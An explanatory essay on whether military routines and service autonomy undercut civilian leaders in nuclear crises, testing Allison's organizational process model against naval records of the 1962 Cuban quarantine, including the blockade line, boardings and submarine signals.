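# How military routines and service autonomy can defeat civilian leaders' orders in nuclear crises

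## What happens between a leader's order and a military action?

In a nuclear crisis, the leaders of nuclear-armed states try to get what they want from each other without a war. They make the large decisions, and military organisations of many thousands of people carry them out. These organisations follow procedures that mostly predate the crisis, and their commanders hold some authority of their own. Since the 1960s, political scientists, historians and former officials have argued about how much control a president or premier has over them once a crisis begins. Much of the argument concerns two weeks in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

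A general who refuses an order and a radar crew that keeps to its usual schedule because nobody telephoned may both produce something the president did not want. Writers often describe both as the military "overriding" civilian leaders, but the two cases have little else in common, and a remedy for one would do nothing about the other. Telling them apart requires knowing what normally happens to an order on its way down.

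### An order on its way down

If an American president wants the Navy to stop certain freighters at sea without shooting, his order goes to the secretary of defence and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters with forces from several services and a broad, continuing mission, usually in one region of the world. The Army, Navy and Air Force are outside this chain of command. They organise, train and equip forces and then provide them to the combatant commands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the president may also send his orders through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. Congress created the present chain in 1986, after several operations had gone badly. In 1962 the heads of the services were more closely involved in operations than they are now. Orders to launch nuclear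 weapons follow separate procedures.

Unless the president or the secretary of defense directs otherwise, *10 USC 164* leaves the combatant commander free to direct every aspect of operations in his command and set the chain of command below him. A fleet commander and a task group commander may stand between him and the destroyer captain who will meet the freighter.

By the time the order reaches that captain, staff officers have added a great deal to it. They have written a mission order that names the objective, the ships, the commander and the dates, and perhaps the decisions he must refer to his superiors. They have probably taken much of it from a contingency plan that other officers drew up years earlier for a somewhat similar situation. The captain's crew also follows standard operating procedures, which are rules fixed in advance for recurring situations, when it hails a ship, signals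 to it and sends a boarding party across. A navy can carry out only a limited set of rehearsed actions on command, known as its repertoire.

Rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when and how the military may use force, matter most when a president wants no shooting. In peacetime, American rules forbid force except in self-defence. But that includes anticipatory self-defence, which lets a captain fire first if another vessel clearly shows that it is about to attack. If the president has only said that he wants no shooting, a captain may still shoot first without breaking the rules. To impose a stricter limit, the president has to know that he needs special rules and have them written.

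In *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford dissertation on how the US Navy behaved in several Cold War confrontations, Bouchard (1988) calls such instructions "mechanisms of indirect control". He lists five: mission orders, contingency plans, standing orders, rules of engagement and the alert system. The alert system places American forces at one of five Defense Readiness Conditions, or DEFCONs, from 5 (normal) to 1 (war imminent or under way). When a president orders DEFCON 3, what his forces do depends on procedures that each major command has written for itself under guidance from the Joint Chiefs. Some commanders may also put their own forces on a higher alert level than the Joint Chiefs have set, though not a lower one. Bouchard thinks that even a secretary of defence may not know everything a higher level sets off. Similarly, Munson (2013) writes in *The Fog of Organizations* that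 when the Kennedy administration went to DEFCON 3 and chose a blockade in October 1962, it triggered long-standing plans around the world whose details it could not have known.

A leader could in principle avoid all this by giving every order himself. Bouchard describes a range from tight to loose control. A commander may act only when told to, act unless a superior vetoes him, decide for himself while superiors watch, or decide for himself with no link to them. A missile crew, which has to check that a launch message is genuine and then work through a checklist, has almost no discretion, while a destroyer captain far from home has a lot. Officers generally prefer looser control, especially in the Navy, which has a long tradition of leaving captains alone. Service autonomy is this freedom of an army, navy or air force to decide for itself how to do its tasks.

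Leaders have good reasons besides tradition to leave operational details to commanders. A few people in a capital cannot follow hundreds of ships and aircraft, and when they try, they tend to focus on one part of the operation, which may not be the dangerous part. In Bouchard's interpretation, Kennedy paid attention to only a very small portion of what his forces were doing during the Cuban missile crisis. The difficulty is more severe with nuclear weapons, where it takes the form of the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when a leader orders their use, but nobody must ever use them without that order.

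### Allison's organizational process model

The best-known theory of why routines matter comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist then at Harvard. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) complained that analysts explain a government's actions as if it were one person weighing the alternatives and picking the best. He called this Model I. His Model II, the organizational process model, treats a government as a loose alliance of large organisations, each doing what it already knows how to do. (Model III, less relevant here, concerns bargaining among the leaders.) He asks the reader to imagine watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. Anyone would at first assume a single player, but after several games a careful observer might suspect that separate organisations owned the rooks, the bishops and the pawns, and that each moved its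 own pieces by a fixed routine.

He explains why organisations work like this with an example from American football. Eleven players cannot work together if each does what seems best at the moment, or if they all wait for the quarterback to instruct them one by one. Instead, the quarterback calls a play the team has rehearsed, and each player runs his part of it. If the quarterback changes his mind at the last second, he usually switches to another rehearsed play. On this view, a president can choose among the routines his forces have practised, but he cannot invent a new one on the spot and expect tens of thousands of people to carry it out.

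Allison thinks that routines determine which options a leader has, what he knows when he chooses, and the details of what his forces then do.

Allison's most vivid example of how routines limit leaders' options is the mobilisation of 1914. Tsar Nicholas, he writes, could order full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no workable plan for anything in between. Had the tsar understood what full mobilisation would set in motion, he would have known that he was choosing war. The air strike that Kennedy's advisers considered in October 1962 is a subtler example. They wanted a "surgical" attack on the missile sites alone, but left the details to the Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with Castro. It designed a strike that would be sure to destroy every missile, with as many as 500 sorties and targets that included airfields, storage depots and artillery. On 21 October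 the general in command of tactical air forces told Kennedy that he could not guarantee a surgical strike would be more than 90 per cent effective. Allison says that this was false. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and so ruled out a small strike without studying it, but civilian experts who studied the question a week later found that moving a missile took six days.

Information also reaches leaders through routines. On 4 October the committee that approved spy flights decided to send a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over western Cuba. The successful flight took place on 14 October. In the ten days between, the State Department pressed for less risky methods and the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilots should fly, though nobody was trying to keep information from Kennedy. He guessed afterwards that he would have chosen less prudently if the photographs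 had come a week later.

China's leaders decided to send troops into the Korean War in 1950, but the troops moved and fired as their army had trained them to. Allison concludes that outsiders should not read subtle intentions into such details. This is a problem in a crisis, because each side studies the details of the other's deployments to infer its intentions.

He concludes that leaders "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organisations do. He quotes Franklin Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, who compared changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and then finding it just as it was.

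Allison called his propositions tendencies that hold "more or less", and he admitted that hardly anyone had yet studied government organisations closely enough to test them. His examples also support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. The surgical strike was not on the list of options in the first week of the crisis but was back on it by the end of the second, after civilians had asked questions, so the Air Force's routine delayed the option but did not eliminate it. He also reports that the advisers turned against an air strike partly because a surprise attack looked to them like Pearl Harbor in reverse, an objection that did not come from any planning routine.

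Allison's evidence also calls for caution because he wrote six years after the crisis and relied heavily on books by Kennedy's aides. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, describes how documents and tape recordings released over the following decades discredited much of what those aides had written, some of which they had known to be false. The idea that organisations run on routines does not depend on any one anecdote, but the anecdotes from 1962 need checking, and the one Allison relied on most, about the naval blockade, has drawn the heaviest criticism.

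### When the forces and the leaders part company

Bouchard starts from the same facts about large organisations but examines them from the fleet's perspective. He sees standing orders and rules of engagement as one way for leaders to exercise control, because they let leaders settle questions in advance that they will later be too far away or too busy to settle. He also says that top officers and civilians normally review a contingency plan together and revise it before anyone carries it out. On his account, routines constrain leaders less than they do on Allison's. They go wrong when the people who wrote them did not foresee the situation, or when the people who rely on them have not read them.

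Bouchard says that when two militaries confront each other in a crisis, three sequences of moves and countermoves run at once and are only partly connected. Historians usually describe a single sequence between two governments. At the political level, national leaders deal with each other. At the strategic level, major military commands react to each other's preparations. At the tactical level, the ships, aircraft and troops on the scene react to each other, often within minutes. The levels separate when leaders have delegated control, the opposing forces are watching each other closely enough to react to every move, and the crisis is acute enough that both governments are using those forces to send signals.

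Separation alone does no harm. The trouble comes with what he calls decoupling, when commanders on the scene decide something different from what the national leaders would have decided in pursuit of their own strategy. He gives seven possible causes:

- communications fail, or information moves too slowly;
- something impairs decision-making at the top;
- events on the scene move too fast;
- the orders are ambiguous or pull two ways;
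- the orders do not suit the tactical situation;
- the standing guidance (plans, rules of engagement and so on) does not suit the crisis;
- a commander deliberately does what he has no authority to do.

To show decoupling, one must find one of these and also show that the commander's decision departed from the leaders' aims. An episode from 1964 shows why the second condition matters. On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats closed at high speed on the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Tonkin Gulf. The *Maddox* fired first, invoking anticipatory self-defence. Afterwards the admiral in command of the Seventh Fleet ordered the ship back to its patrol without waiting for Washington, and President Johnson then ordered the same thing. The admiral had acted before the president on a matter that could have led to more fighting, but this was not decoupling, because he had chosen what Johnson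 wanted.

The weakness of the definition is that it depends on what leaders *would have* decided. Often they had no view because they had never heard of the patrol or procedure in question, so historians have to guess. The definition works best where a leader stated his aim beforehand or reacted clearly afterwards.

### Five ways an order can fail

Allison's routines and Bouchard's causes together yield five kinds of failure, which differ in what the people on the scene knew and what they were trying to do.

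1. A routine runs because nobody stopped it. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, had received a war warning and had learned that Tokyo was telling its embassies to destroy their codes. The fleet nevertheless did that morning what it had done the morning before, as Allison points out. Nobody had weighed the warnings and decided that it should stay in harbour.

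2. People fit an order to an existing plan. They obey, after a fashion, by doing the nearest thing they already know how to do or already wanted to do. During the Cuban crisis, Munson relates, Kennedy told the State Department to open talks with Turkey about removing American missiles there. Officials treated this as part of a scheme they had long favoured, a common NATO deterrent that would take years to arrange, and never raised the matter with the Turks.

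3. An order or a report arrives late. On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of what looked like a large missile. His report reached headquarters on 21 September, a normal interval for a message that had to pass from hand to hand. Two days earlier the heads of American intelligence had met on Cuba and endorsed the estimate that Moscow would not put such missiles there. Orders travelling down can miss events in the same way.

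4. A commander uses delegated authority in a way the leader did not foresee. Bouchard calls this an unanticipated authorised action. A commander moves ships into battle positions, steps up surveillance of a sensitive target or fires in self-defence, all within his instructions, and the president is surprised. Usually, Bouchard thinks, the president has ordered an operation without understanding everything that commanders may do in order to carry it out. Vague orders make it more likely.

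5. Someone deliberately resists. An officer refuses, stalls or does what he knows he may not do. Bouchard separates the officer who departs from orders because he believes it will serve the leader's purpose better, and who reports at once what he has done, from the one who acts out of opposition or contempt and tries to hide it. He judges both to be exceedingly rare.

The last case is the only one in which someone sets out to defy the leader. It is also the hardest to count, because officers with the most to hide leave the fewest records, so "exceedingly rare" can describe only the known cases. It can be hard to distinguish from delegated authority too, since an officer given a vague order may stretch it to cover what he already wanted to do, then say with some truth that nobody told him not to. The list excludes genuine accidents, such as a collision or a misfired weapon, because they can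 happen without an order.

### October 1962 in outline

By the autumn of 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. The Soviet government had been shipping arms to Cuba for months, and American intelligence had judged that the shipments would not include missiles that could strike the United States. The dates below come from Allison and Bernstein.

- **14 October.** A U-2 photographs Soviet missile sites in western Cuba.
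- **16 October.** Kennedy begins to meet in secret with a chosen group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Over the next days they consider doing nothing, diplomacy, an air strike, an invasion and a blockade.
- **21 October.** The National Security Council ratifies the choice of a blockade.
- **22 October.** At 7 p.m. Kennedy tells the public about the missiles, demands their removal and announces a "quarantine" on offensive weapons bound for Cuba. The government prefers that word because a blockade raises difficulties in international law.
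- **23 October.** The Organization of American States gives its approval, and Kennedy proclaims the quarantine.
- **24 October.** The quarantine takes effect at 10 a.m. Soviet dry cargo ships on their way to Cuba stop rather than cross the line.
- **25 October.** The Navy hails a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, and lets it go on without boarding it.
- **26 October.** A Navy party boards and inspects the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, and allows it to proceed.
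- **27 October.** The Soviet government publicly demands that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy agrees in secret, through his brother Robert, on condition that Moscow never reveal the bargain. Only about half of his top advisers know of it.
- **28 October.** The Soviet government publicly promises to withdraw its missiles, and the United States appears to promise not to invade Cuba. The two governments go on arguing for some weeks about Soviet bombers on the island and about inspection.

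## Did the US Navy defy Kennedy during the blockade of Cuba?

The blockade is Allison's main example of an organisation that carried out a president's order in its own way. He argued that Kennedy told the Navy on 23 October to stop Soviet ships closer to Cuba, but that it left its destroyers about 500 miles out. He thought that, as a result, Soviet ships reached the destroyers too early and Kennedy had to let one or more of them through. On the evening of 24 October the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, went to Flag Plot, the Navy's command room in the Pentagon, to ask how the Navy would make its first interception. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, told him to go back to his office. These claims rest on different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

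Even if the Navy did ignore an order, that would be deliberate resistance, so it is an odd example of Allison's model, which is mostly about routines. Allison did allow for such cases, though, by proposing that an organisation will resist a task that conflicts with its existing goals.

### Where the destroyers were

On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested to Kennedy that the Navy planned to stop ships too far from Cuba, beyond the range of jets based there, which gave Khrushchev too little time to make a hard decision. Kennedy's circle later said that the president agreed at once, telephoned McNamara to have the ships stopped closer to Cuba, and got his way over the Navy's emotional protests. Allison doubted that Kennedy had got his way, and used arithmetic to test the claim.

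The Defense Department had announced that men from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded the Lebanese freighter *Marucla* (he spells it *Marcula*) at 7.50 a.m. on 26 October, 180 miles northeast of Nassau. The Navy had been trailing the freighter since about 10.30 the previous evening. He wrote that "simple calculations" suggested the *Pierce* must have been stationed on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from Cape Maisi at the eastern tip of Cuba. He does not print the calculations, but they are easy to reconstruct. The boarding took place a little over 400 nautical miles from Cape Maisi. A freighter making 10 to 20 knots covers about 95 to 185 nautical miles in nine hours and twenty minutes. If the *Marucla* was heading roughly southwest, the trailing began somewhere between 470 and 550 miles from the cape.

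That fits an arc at 500 miles. But the calculation locates only one ship, and to infer the position of the whole line from it, he had to assume that the *Pierce* was still at its post when it met the freighter. Bouchard, himself a naval officer, went through the Navy's records two decades later and printed the coordinates of all twelve stations on the first quarantine line, which the Navy called "Walnut". The *Pierce* started at the fifth, at 23° north and 65°40′ west, more than 500 nautical miles from where it boarded the *Marucla*. The destroyer had therefore moved far from its post by then, so its position is very little evidence of where the line was.

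Allison was nevertheless right. The twelve stations all lie roughly 500 nautical miles from Cape Maisi, and the documents Bouchard used, including a situation report that the Joint Chiefs issued on 25 October, consistently show that the Navy kept the line there from 24 to 30 October. Dan Caldwell had tried to settle the question in 1978, in *A Research Note on the Quarantine of Cuba*, using the recorded positions of eleven Navy ships. Bouchard objects that only five of the eleven had stations on the line. Those five were still on their way from port before the morning of 24 October, and afterwards they often left their stations to refuel or to follow Soviet ships. The last objection also applies to the inference from the *Pierce*.

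The Navy's historians agree about the arc. In Garthoff, Poole and Barlow (1992), *A New Look at the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of three papers from a Navy colloquium, Jeffrey Barlow of the Naval Historical Center also explains why the line eventually moved. Aircraft had found the Cuban air force in no condition to attack ships, so on 30 and 31 October the destroyers moved to a new line, "Chestnut", just outside the Bahamas. Chestnut came within about 280 nautical miles of Cuba, according to Bouchard, and needed ten destroyers instead of the sixteen Walnut had needed.

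The blockade line stayed where it was for a week after Kennedy supposedly ordered it moved, but it is harder to establish whether he gave such an order. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that his brother told McNamara to bring the line in from 800 miles to 500. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger also remembered a line at 800 miles, but there was no line at that distance.

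Bouchard considers four things that Kennedy and McNamara might have said to each other that evening:

- Kennedy gave a plain order to move the line and Anderson refused to carry it out.
- Kennedy wrongly believed that the line was at 800 miles, and McNamara told him it was already at 500. This would explain the memoirs. But Anderson had briefed the president on the 500-mile plan only two days before.
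- Kennedy wanted to move the line from 500 miles to 300 and let someone talk him out of it.
- Kennedy wanted to delay the first boardings, and mentioned a closer line as one way to do it. McNamara consulted Anderson, who preferred to stay out of range of Cuban aircraft until the Navy knew how dangerous they were. They agreed instead that no one would board a Soviet ship until it reached the 500-mile arc.

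He thinks the last is the most likely, partly because Kennedy probably misunderstood the word "intercept". Naval officers used it to mean coming close enough to identify a ship and then following it, but Kennedy probably took it to mean stopping and boarding. Since the Navy's orders put no limit on how far out a captain could intercept, the president had reason to fear that boardings would begin well beyond the arc. If so, his call had some effect, even though it did not move any destroyers.

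This is a reasonable guess, but no record of the call supports it, and it is hard to reconcile with some of his other evidence. He rejects the third possibility partly because Anderson told him in 1988 that he had never tried to persuade anyone to keep the line at 500 miles. Yet in the version he prefers, Anderson recommends keeping it there. He also notes that the orders for the first morning gave captains a time to begin boarding (10 a.m.) but no location. He supposes that the Navy expected the Soviet ships to reach the arc at about that time, but admits he cannot prove it.

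The case against outright refusal is much stronger. Anderson's denials should count for little, since he was unlikely to confess to insubordination. But Kennedy followed the positions of the Navy's ships on charts in the White House Situation Room, and McNamara saw them in Flag Plot at least once a day, so the Navy could not have pretended to move twenty warships. Vice Admiral Alfred Ward, who commanded the quarantine force, also noted in his diary that on 20 October Anderson had accepted that Cuban forces were no serious threat beyond about 180 nautical miles, and that the line could be closer. Having been flexible about the distance then, Anderson is unlikely to have defied the president over it three days later. The Navy did leave the line at 500 miles, but there is no good evidence that it did so against an order.

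### Did Soviet ships slip through?

The Soviet tanker *Vinnitsa* arrived in Havana to a dockside rally for its crew, who had "run the blockade". Allison dates the arrival to 26 October. Officially, the first tanker to pass the blockade line was the *Bucharest*, which the Navy hailed on the morning of the 25th. Allison pointed out that the two could not be the same ship, because a tanker at 10 to 20 knots covers 240 to 480 nautical miles in a day and Havana is nearly 700 miles from the line's closest station. So a different tanker had got in, and he concluded that Kennedy had probably had to let it pass because the Navy would not move.

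The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because it assumes that the *Vinnitsa* was still outside the line when the quarantine took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October. The CIA's report for the 25th, with information up to 6 a.m., mentions only two Soviet ships that had reached Cuba since the 23rd, one of them a tanker, and puts both well inside the zone before the quarantine began. Bouchard identifies the tanker as the *Vinnitsa* and the other ship as the *Leninsky Komsomol*, a freighter carrying bombers. The tanker's speed confirms that it was already inside the line. If it was in port by 6 a.m. on the 25th, it had been under way for at most 20 hours since the quarantine began, and even at 20 knots it could have covered no more than 400 miles. The line was about 500 miles from the nearest Cuban shore.

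Kennedy let the tanker *Bucharest* cross the quarantine line. The quarantine covered offensive weapons, and civilians had made only one major change to the Navy's plan before it took effect, which was to remove petroleum from the list of forbidden goods. Resistance from the admirals isn't needed to explain this crossing either.

The claim also assumes that Soviet ships were approaching the line while Kennedy tried to buy time, but most were not. On 23 October, 25 Soviet ships were on their way to Cuba. American intelligence suspected that 16 of them were carrying military cargo, and all 16 turned back. The CIA estimated that the ships that had reversed course by the 25th did so at around noon on the 23rd, Washington time. Michael Dobbs (2008), who plotted the ships' movements for *One Minute to Midnight*, believes that one suspected missile carrier, the *Kimovsk*, turned even earlier, in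 the small hours of that morning. On either account, the ships that mattered most had turned for home before the evening when Kennedy supposedly asked for a closer line to give Khrushchev time to think. The longest-range missiles meant for Cuba were all still at sea, according to Garthoff and colleagues, and they never arrived.

No one in Washington knew until 24 October that Soviet ships had stopped the day before. On the morning of the 24th, the carrier *Essex* had orders to stop and board the freighter *Gagarin*, and the cruiser *Newport News* was to intercept the *Poltava*, which the Navy suspected of carrying missiles. Neither Soviet ship appeared. At about ten o'clock, during an ExComm meeting, Kennedy received the first report that Soviet ships had stopped, and aircraft confirmed it over the following hours.

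The quarantine is limited evidence about civilian control because no Soviet captain resisted it. Admiral Robert Dennison, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, later said that it had succeeded without ever being tested. His fleet had orders to destroy any ship whose crew put up organised resistance to a boarding party. It is unknown whether Kennedy could have held the Navy back in that situation, or would have wanted to.

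### Who decided to board?

Until the middle of 24 October, Kennedy controlled the quarantine rather loosely. The White House had approved a list of ships to board and a time to start, and then waited. Once Kennedy knew that the Soviet ships had stopped, an order went out to the fleet: "Do not stop and board. Keep under surveillance. Make continuous reports." From then on, the White House decided on each boarding after long discussions, and no naval commander could board a ship of any nationality on his own authority.

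In *Essence of Decision*, the 1971 book that grew out of his paper, Allison wrote that political leaders repeatedly gave local commanders direct orders about the details of their operations. Bouchard wrote to or interviewed the officers involved, including the captains of both destroyers that boarded the *Marucla*, and none remembered hearing the president or McNamara on the radio. Orders went from McNamara to Taylor or Anderson, then to Dennison and then to Ward. The White House could listen to the radio circuit and sometimes used it to ask for more information, but not to give commands.

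The boarding of the *Marucla* shows how little of the operation Kennedy had to specify. He chose the ship, and Ward told two destroyers to board it at first light. The sailors then followed a 1959 Navy manual, *Law of Naval Warfare*, except for a subsection that applied only in wartime, which the fleet's orders had already removed. Ward and Dennison's staff asked a few questions over the radio during the search, while Washington listened in silence. Kennedy got what he wanted, although a manual he had probably never seen determined almost everything about the boarding beyond his decision that it should happen.

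### The quarrel in Flag Plot

Allison tells the scene with relish. In his account, McNamara questioned Anderson harshly. When he asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to say what he was carrying, Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations in his face and shouted that it was all in there. McNamara said he did not give a damn what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson ended by telling McNamara that if he and his deputy went back to their offices, the Navy would run the blockade.

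Some of this cannot be right. Bouchard points out that the Navy's general regulations had no guidance on blockades, so if Anderson held up a book it was probably *Law of Naval Warfare*. Walter Poole, a historian for the Joint Chiefs and a contributor to Garthoff and colleagues, calls the two sides' accounts "totally irreconcilable". Anderson said McNamara kept asking why a destroyer had left the line. By his account, it was following a submarine that the Navy had found through intelligence the press officials in McNamara's party were not cleared to hear about. Anderson took McNamara aside, explained this, and then suggested, in what he thought was a joking tone, that McNamara go back to his quarters and let the Navy handle it. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, remembered a question about Soviet ships that refused to stop, and a furious Anderson replying that it was none of McNamara's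 business and that the Navy had been doing this since the days of John Paul Jones. Anderson vehemently denied this for the rest of his life. Poole thinks Jones's name may have come up in a different argument three days later.

The two accounts disagree about what McNamara and Anderson were discussing and about Anderson's temper. In both, Anderson tells McNamara, his civilian superior, to leave the matter to the Navy, but he doesn't refuse an order. McNamara left knowing about the destroyer and, according to Bouchard, approved what it was doing.

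Bouchard concludes that the quarrel shows how two proud men behave under stress, but very little about how organisations behave. He cites the admirals who ran the quarantine, who worked at a distance from McNamara and minded civilian control much less. Dennison said that the White House never called him. Ward accepted that his task was political: "We were not there to sink ships or shoot anyone."

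Anderson's conduct also reflected more than his personality. He was defending a view, shared by many of his colleagues, about who should run naval operations. On 23 October, when he learned that the White House would decide which ships to board, he wrote to McNamara that he did not intend to interfere any further with the admirals on the scene. He also put three senior officers on a continuous watch in his office. He recalled that they were there to keep the president and McNamara fully informed and "to prevent any civilian encroachment on military operations". Gilpatric had recently sent a squadron of the Navy's best fighters to Florida without going through the Joint Chiefs, and Anderson said that he objected to this in principle as well as to the way it was done. Charles Griffin, one of the three admirals on the watch, said that the Navy had wanted clear orders and the freedom to carry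 them out, whereas McNamara wanted to know in detail how it would perform each task.

The confrontation took place, but its exact words are lost. It is good evidence that the Navy cared about its autonomy, but only weak evidence that it used that autonomy to thwart the president. Official histories are not neutral on this question. *Cordon of Steel* (Utz 1993), a Naval Historical Center account, opens with Kennedy telling Anderson that the matter seems to be up to the Navy, and Anderson promising that the Navy will not let him down. Kennedy's aides had an interest too, since a story about overbearing admirals made the president look firmer. The most useful documents on the quarantine are routine records that officials wrote at the time for other purposes, such as tables of stations and daily shipping reports.

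### How to tell a submarine to surface

The Navy's most intense encounters were with Soviet submarines. *Essence of Decision* claims that American destroyers met them under standard procedures before Kennedy and his advisers knew, and that McNamara found out during his visit to Flag Plot. Bouchard's chronology contradicts this. McNamara had approved orders that explicitly applied the quarantine to submarines. On the evening of 23 October Kennedy heard that some were approaching and, by his brother's account, told the Navy to give the highest priority to tracking them. The first confirmed contact came at 3.29 p.m. on the 24th, some hours after the ExComm had discussed the subject.

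However, the orders did not explain how to warn a submarine. If a ship ignored signals to stop, the Navy was to fire a shot across its bow "or, in case of submarines, equivalent warning action". McNamara noticed the gap, and on the evening of the 23rd he went to the chief of naval operations' office to ask how a destroyer could tell a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. Anderson was in a meeting, so Griffin dealt with it. He and Dennison's staff devised a procedure, which McNamara approved immediately. A ship or aircraft would drop four or five small explosive charges, and it might also send the letters IDKCA by sonar, meaning "rise to surface". The submarine should then surface on an easterly course. The fleet received the procedure five hours before the quarantine began. The next day the United States broadcast it worldwide in a notice to mariners, the usual way to warn of hazards at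 sea.

Ernest May and Philip Zelikow's *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997) transcribes a recording of the ExComm's discussion on the morning of 24 October. McNamara explained that the charges were practice depth charges, small enough to hit a submarine without damaging it. Kennedy asked what would happen if the submarine did not surface, or acted to help a merchant ship. He said he did not want the first thing the United States attacked to be a Soviet submarine, and would much rather it were a merchant ship. McNamara answered that holding back would be extremely dangerous because the Navy could easily lose a ship, and Kennedy let the procedure stand.

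This exchange complicates Bouchard's view that the Navy hunted submarines essentially as the president desired. Kennedy accepted the rules, but he was uneasy about where they could lead, and he first discussed them with his advisers after they had gone out to the fleet. He was worried about a procedure that his own secretary of defence had requested the night before to make an encounter safer, not about an old naval routine. If a captain had followed the new procedure and a fight had broken out, he would have been using delegated authority in a way Kennedy had not intended, without defying anyone.

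The procedure worked badly. IDKCA was not in the international code of signals, so a Soviet captain could understand it only if Moscow had told him what it meant. The admiral in charge of the *Essex* group, the commander of his destroyers and the captain of another destroyer, which trailed one submarine for 35 hours, all told Bouchard that they had known nothing about the special signals. The Navy located five submarines with certainty and used the signals on at least two of them. Aircraft dropped the practice charges, while ships dropped hand grenades. The submarines more or less ignored both and came up when they needed air, repairs or to recharge their batteries. One frustrated destroyer commander asked permission to drop full-sized depth charges at a distance as a stronger signal, but his superior refused.

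Bouchard found no serious incident, and judged the small charges safe because the Navy routinely used them on its own submarines. He also rejected the political scientist John Steinbruner's claim that the Navy had been threatening part of the Soviet nuclear deterrent, arguing that these submarines carried only torpedoes. But he wrote before the Soviet crews had given their accounts, including of what happened aboard the *B-59*, and before Western historians knew that each submarine heading for Cuba carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

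### What is left of the theory?

If the Navy did not disobey, the organizational process model loses its most dramatic example, but much of the model still holds. The quarantine relied on routines. Dennison's staff based their orders on a plan for a total blockade that they had issued on 3 October, before anyone had photographed a missile, and the boarding party worked from a manual. Allison's rule of thumb, that the best guide to what an organisation does today is what it did yesterday, would have predicted much of this, but not how easily civilians changed the parts they cared about.

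The submarine signals count against the model's claim that leaders cannot invent a routine on the spot, since McNamara and an admiral produced a new one in an evening. Bouchard first presents this as a failed prediction, but takes that back in a footnote. He argues that the signals let the Navy act against Soviet submarines in a way its peacetime rules did not allow, so the model, "properly applied", predicts that the Navy would welcome them. This defence is too easy, because a model that predicts organisations will resist civilian interference except when they like it can fit almost any behaviour. Testing it would require writing down what the Navy wanted before looking at what it did.

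Critics had attacked the theory on more general grounds long before the naval records were open. Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that it underestimates the president's power. A president appoints the people who run the agencies, decides which of them to listen to, and can change routines he dislikes. Organisations make policy on their own only where he is not paying attention, and what he attends to depends on what he values. Krasner also objected on moral grounds that if leaders can blame the bureaucracy for what their governments do, voters have no one to hold responsible.

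The quarantine largely bears him out. Kennedy controlled the boardings because he cared about them. But he paid less attention to the submarine hunt, the most dangerous thing the Navy was doing, which the ExComm treated as a supporting operation. Navy aircraft carried live homing torpedoes while they tracked the submarines. Their commanders could order this on their own authority, and Bouchard could not establish that Kennedy knew about it. If Kennedy didn't know, he could not have used his power to change the routine. Krasner could fairly answer that a president is still responsible for what he neglects to ask, but he would then be conceding that routines govern whatever a president neglects.

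In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond questioned Allison's reasoning that because organisations follow simple rules, their behaviour will be crude and easy to predict. Simple rules can produce very complex behaviour when many operate together. A chess program, for example, consists of elementary instructions but can beat the person who wrote it. Bendor and Hammond added that organisations exist partly because they overcome the limits of individual minds, so it is odd to treat their procedures mainly as a handicap.

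The search for Soviet ships combined tasks that each crew had rehearsed many times. On average it involved 46 ships, 240 aircraft and about 30,000 people, according to Garthoff and colleagues. Aircraft made more than 200 sightings of interest and ships only 50, so usually an aircraft found a merchant ship first and the Navy then directed a destroyer towards it. Together the crews followed traffic across a large part of the Atlantic, which White House advisers could not have arranged from scratch in a week. Even the new submarine signals combined existing equipment, since the aircraft already carried practice charges and the ships already had sonar and grenades. Allison's own football example supports the same conclusion.

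David Welch (1992) reviewed two decades of work in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* and was disappointed by how little of it supported the original propositions. He found little evidence, in the missile crisis or elsewhere, that routines had rigidly constrained leaders, who had often managed to set them aside when they wanted to. To show such a constraint, one must show that sailors followed a manual and also that the leader wanted something else and could not get it. This standard is demanding but sensible, and by it the *Marucla* boarding is a case of a routine serving a president well.

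Someone who accepts all of this could still fear routines in a faster crisis, and the usual example is the summer of 1914. *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) distinguishes several reasons why leaders might cling to a mobilisation plan: their staff follow habit, railway timetables make improvisation dangerous, the leaders believe that whoever attacks first will win, or they never asked what the plan contained. Only the first is the kind of rigidity the model describes, and each of the others needs a different remedy. Levy thought that routines can help to cause a war in combination with political and strategic pressures, and that writers on 1914 had often attributed the effects of all three to the plans.

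The slow pace of the blockade may explain why Kennedy had a comparatively easy time controlling the Navy. Bouchard observes that merchant ships move slowly and hunting submarines takes time, so the president was able to learn what the Navy planned to do and change it. Bouchard suspects that Kennedy grasped this advantage only by intuition, since it played no explicit part in the decision. An air strike would have given him far less chance to reconsider. The blockade is therefore weak evidence about how much control a leader keeps when events move too fast for him to ask questions.

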